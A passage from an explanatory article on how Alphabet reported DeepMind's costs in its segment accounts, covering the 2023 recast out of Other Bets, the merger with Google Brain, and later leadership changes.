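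Alphabet therefore published a single operating loss for Other Bets, a very mixed group of businesses that included Waymo's self-driving cars, Verily's health technology and an internet provider. An outsider could have found DeepMind's share only by subtracting the losses of all the others, which Alphabet did not publish. The group's income statement did not show DeepMind's costs separately either, because it has one line for all research and development, which came to $39.5 billion in 2022. The UK company's expenses that year, about $1.25 billion at the average exchange rate, were roughly 3 per cent of that total.

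Alphabet also reports some costs outside its segments. In 2018 these included head-office administration and a fine from the European Commission. Alphabet later called this line "corporate costs, unallocated", and by the end of 2023 had renamed it "Alphabet-level activities".

Businesses can move between these categories. Early in 2018 Nest, which makes thermostats and other home devices, joined Google's hardware team, and Alphabet moved Nest's results from Other Bets to Google. It also recast the figures for 2016 and 2017, restating them as if Nest had been in the Google segment all along. A recast makes the years comparable and leaves the group's total profit unchanged.

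### When DeepMind was in Other Bets

There is little evidence that DeepMind was an Other Bet from 2015, although it was a loss-making research business some distance from search. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2017) lists Access, Calico, CapitalG, GV, Nest, Verily, Waymo and X as businesses outside Google. The 2018 list is the same without Nest. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2020), which covers 2019, names Waymo and Verily in its description of Other Bets. DeepMind is missing from all three passages, but Alphabet introduced the 2017 and 2018 lists with "such as", so the omission does not prove that it counted DeepMind elsewhere.

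Alphabet's 2018 report has two weak, conflicting clues about whether DeepMind was counted under Other Bets or Google. The report credited Other Bets with machine learning that helps doctors detect eye diseases, which DeepMind had worked on with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, but Verily worked on eye disease too. The report's account of Google mentioned the use of machine learning to save energy in data centres, a well-known DeepMind project, but the data centres were Google's.

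On 2 February 2023, Alphabet (2023) announced that DeepMind, "previously reported within Other Bets", was leaving the segment. Alphabet then recast its figures back to 2021, which reduced the Other Bets loss for that year by $1.2 billion. DeepMind was therefore almost certainly in Other Bets in 2021 and 2022. It may well have been there earlier, but a starting date of 2015 is an assumption.

### How a profitable company added to a segment's loss

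The internal fees that made the UK company profitable from 2020 did not count as revenue for Other Bets. The published segment revenues and gains on currency hedges together equal Alphabet's revenue from outside customers, so the segment figures cannot include internal payments. The UK company's 2022 fees were also too large to have been included, since they came to about $1.3 billion, while all of Other Bets had revenue of $1.1 billion, mainly from health technology and internet services.

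In 2022 the UK company spent £1,010 million and billed £1,081 million, which gave it an operating profit of £71 million. The group's figures correctly leave out this internal billing but include the spending on researchers and computers. If Alphabet assigned all of that spending to Other Bets, DeepMind's work added about £1,010 million to the segment's loss.

The £1,010 million is only a rough guide to the amount in Other Bets, because much of it was internal charges and the laboratory also had costs outside the UK company.

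### The changes of 2023

Alphabet announced the first change with its results for the last quarter of 2022. From January 2023 it would report DeepMind as part of its corporate costs, "reflecting its increasing collaboration with Google Services, Google Cloud, and Other Bets". On the *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), Sundar Pichai gave the same reason and called DeepMind integral to the company's future in AI.

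Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, gave more detail after a Goldman Sachs analyst remarked that Other Bets' losses were higher than some outsiders expected. She said Alphabet moved an Other Bet into Google only when it supported products within Google or Alphabet more broadly. Her example was Chronicle, a cybersecurity business that had joined Google Cloud. DeepMind supported all three segments, so Alphabet put it in corporate costs instead.

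This explanation is reasonable, but Alphabet already divided some shared research costs among the segments according to how much each benefited, and it could have done the same with DeepMind's. Leaving DeepMind's costs unallocated kept them out of the results of the businesses that used its research. Google Cloud, for instance, reported its first profits in 2023 without deducting the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models.

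The change also made Other Bets look less expensive when investors were asking about its losses. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and Alphabet disclosed the effect in April by publishing the old and new figures together.

The second change came on 20 April 2023, when Alphabet announced that it would combine DeepMind with the Brain team, part of Google Research, as Google DeepMind. Alphabet's chief accountant, Amie Thuener, wrote the same day in *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023) that the merger would not affect the first-quarter results. Alphabet would report the combined group in corporate costs from the second quarter.

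| Period | Where Alphabet reported the costs |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022, as first published | DeepMind in Other Bets |
| January to March 2023 | DeepMind in unallocated corporate costs |
| From April 2023 | Google DeepMind, including the Brain team, in unallocated corporate costs |

DeepMind's move out of Other Bets therefore came before the merger and did not result from it. Alphabet had announced it eleven weeks earlier.

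Alphabet recast its earlier results for DeepMind but apparently not for Brain. The segment results for the fourth quarter of 2022 that it published in April 2023, before Brain's costs moved, are identical to those it published in January 2024. Corporate costs from before and after April 2023 are therefore not directly comparable, because only the later quarters include the Brain team as part of Google DeepMind. Moving the team's costs did not change Alphabet's total research spending, which was $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2023 according to its *Form 10-Q*.

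### One quarter before and after the recast

DeepMind's cost is hard to work out even with both sets of figures, as the fourth quarter of 2022 shows. Alphabet (2023) published both sets with its results on 25 April. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a minus sign in the first two columns means a loss.

| Operating result, fourth quarter of 2022 | First published | Recast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
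| Google Services | 21,101 | 20,222 | −879 |
| Google Cloud | −480 | −186 | +294 |
| Other Bets | −1,631 | −1,237 | +394 |
| Corporate costs, unallocated | −830 | −639 | +191 |
| Total | 18,160 | 18,160 | 0 |

The Other Bets loss fell by $394 million, or 24 per cent. Corporate costs also fell, from $830 million to $639 million. If DeepMind's departure had been the only change, corporate costs would have risen by the same $394 million, to $1,224 million.

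The reason is that, at the same time, Alphabet changed how it divided shared costs. It moved some spending on consumer-facing projects from corporate costs to Google Services. It also adopted a new measure of how much each segment benefited from shared research and development, such as the tools its programmers use. According to Thuener, the segments together now bore more of the previously unallocated costs, and some costs moved from Google Cloud to Google Services.

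If these other changes did not affect Other Bets, then DeepMind accounted for the whole $394 million. In that case, Google Services took on $585 million of other costs from the corporate line and $294 million from Google Cloud, which add up to its $879 million. But the totals would also match if Other Bets had received, say, $50 million of newly allocated costs and DeepMind's true figure were $444 million. Alphabet did not publish the separate effects. The $394 million is a fair indication of DeepMind's size within the segment, but not a reliable figure for its cost.

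Full-year comparisons with the UK accounts give another reason for caution, because the two sets of figures moved in opposite directions, which two good measures of the same thing would not normally do. The recast reduced the Other Bets loss by $1,230 million for 2021 and by $1,447 million for 2022, a reduction 18 per cent larger. Over the same period, the UK company's expenses, converted to dollars at average exchange rates, fell by more than a quarter, from about $1.7 billion to about $1.25 billion. The new allocation rules, the laboratory's work outside the UK company and differences in internal charges could each explain part of the discrepancy.

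### What was in the $3,034 million loss

For the fourth quarter of 2023, Alphabet (2024) reported a loss of $3,034 million on Alphabet-level activities, nearly five times the recast figure for a year earlier. These activities included much besides Google DeepMind.

The largest item that Alphabet put a number on was the $1,203 million cost of cutting staff and offices in the quarter, almost all of it for giving up office space. The closures brought forward another $62 million of rent and depreciation. The line also included philanthropy, some of the group's finance, personnel and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. Gains on currency hedges reduced the loss by $150 million, so the costs before hedging were $3,184 million.

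Subtracting the office and staff charges leaves about $1.9 billion. That covered Google DeepMind, any other shared AI research and all remaining corporate costs, so it is closer to an upper limit on Google DeepMind's share of the line than an estimate of it. For comparison, expenses in 2023 averaged about $430 million a quarter at the UK company, which was only part of the merged organisation.

Most of the increase from the previous year also had little to do with AI. The hedging gain was much larger in the fourth quarter of 2022, at $669 million, and without it the costs in the line would have been $1,308 million. Excluding hedging gains and the office and staff charges, costs rose by about $600 million in a year. The arrival of the Brain team must explain some of that rise, and growing spending on AI models probably explains more.

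The losses on this line have since grown. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* lists them as $9.2 billion for 2023, $10.5 billion for 2024 and $16.8 billion for 2025. The 2023 figure includes most of the $3.9 billion that Alphabet spent that year on cutting staff and offices.

### The merger as an organisation

Google started Brain, a deep-learning team, in California in 2011. Brain researchers helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. Brain and DeepMind had been part of the same corporate group for nine years, with different managers, and had often worked on similar problems. In February 2023, Pichai still listed Google's language models, LaMDA and PaLM, separately from DeepMind's work.

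Under the plan Pichai announced in April, Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. He reported to Pichai and advised both Google DeepMind and Google Research. His first large task was to help lead development of a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Alphabet launched them as Gemini in December 2023.

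Google Research lost Brain but continued under James Manyika, a senior Google executive. It kept working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate, so the merger did not bring all of Google's AI researchers under Hassabis.

Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress than two. Journalists put more weight on competition. BNN Bloomberg (2023) had reported in February that Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Android Central's *Alphabet reports $69.8B in revenue amid mass layoffs and increased AI focus* linked the merger to Google's effort to regain lost ground. The two explanations are compatible, since companies mainly want to speed up when they fear they are too slow. The timing favours the journalists' emphasis, because Google had kept two laboratories since 2014 and merged them less than five months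 after ChatGPT appeared.

The merger gave Hassabis a larger organisation and tied it more closely to Google's products, two years after the founders' attempt to win independence failed. But the directors of the UK company called the merger an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no impact on the company's operations.

This was a defensible description of the company they were responsible for. DeepMind Technologies Limited had the same owner before and after the merger, and its only customers were still other Alphabet companies. It had no employees, so putting two teams under one manager did not move anyone onto or off its payroll. Its expenses rose by 38 per cent in 2023, but paying for more research did not change the nature of its business. The phrase would be badly misleading as a description of the laboratory, because the merger changed who worked under Hassabis and what they were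 building.

That arrangement lasted a little over three years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* that in August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, Dean left the company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, began running it day to day from California, reporting to Pichai. Engineers at the laboratory saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters, which Google denied.
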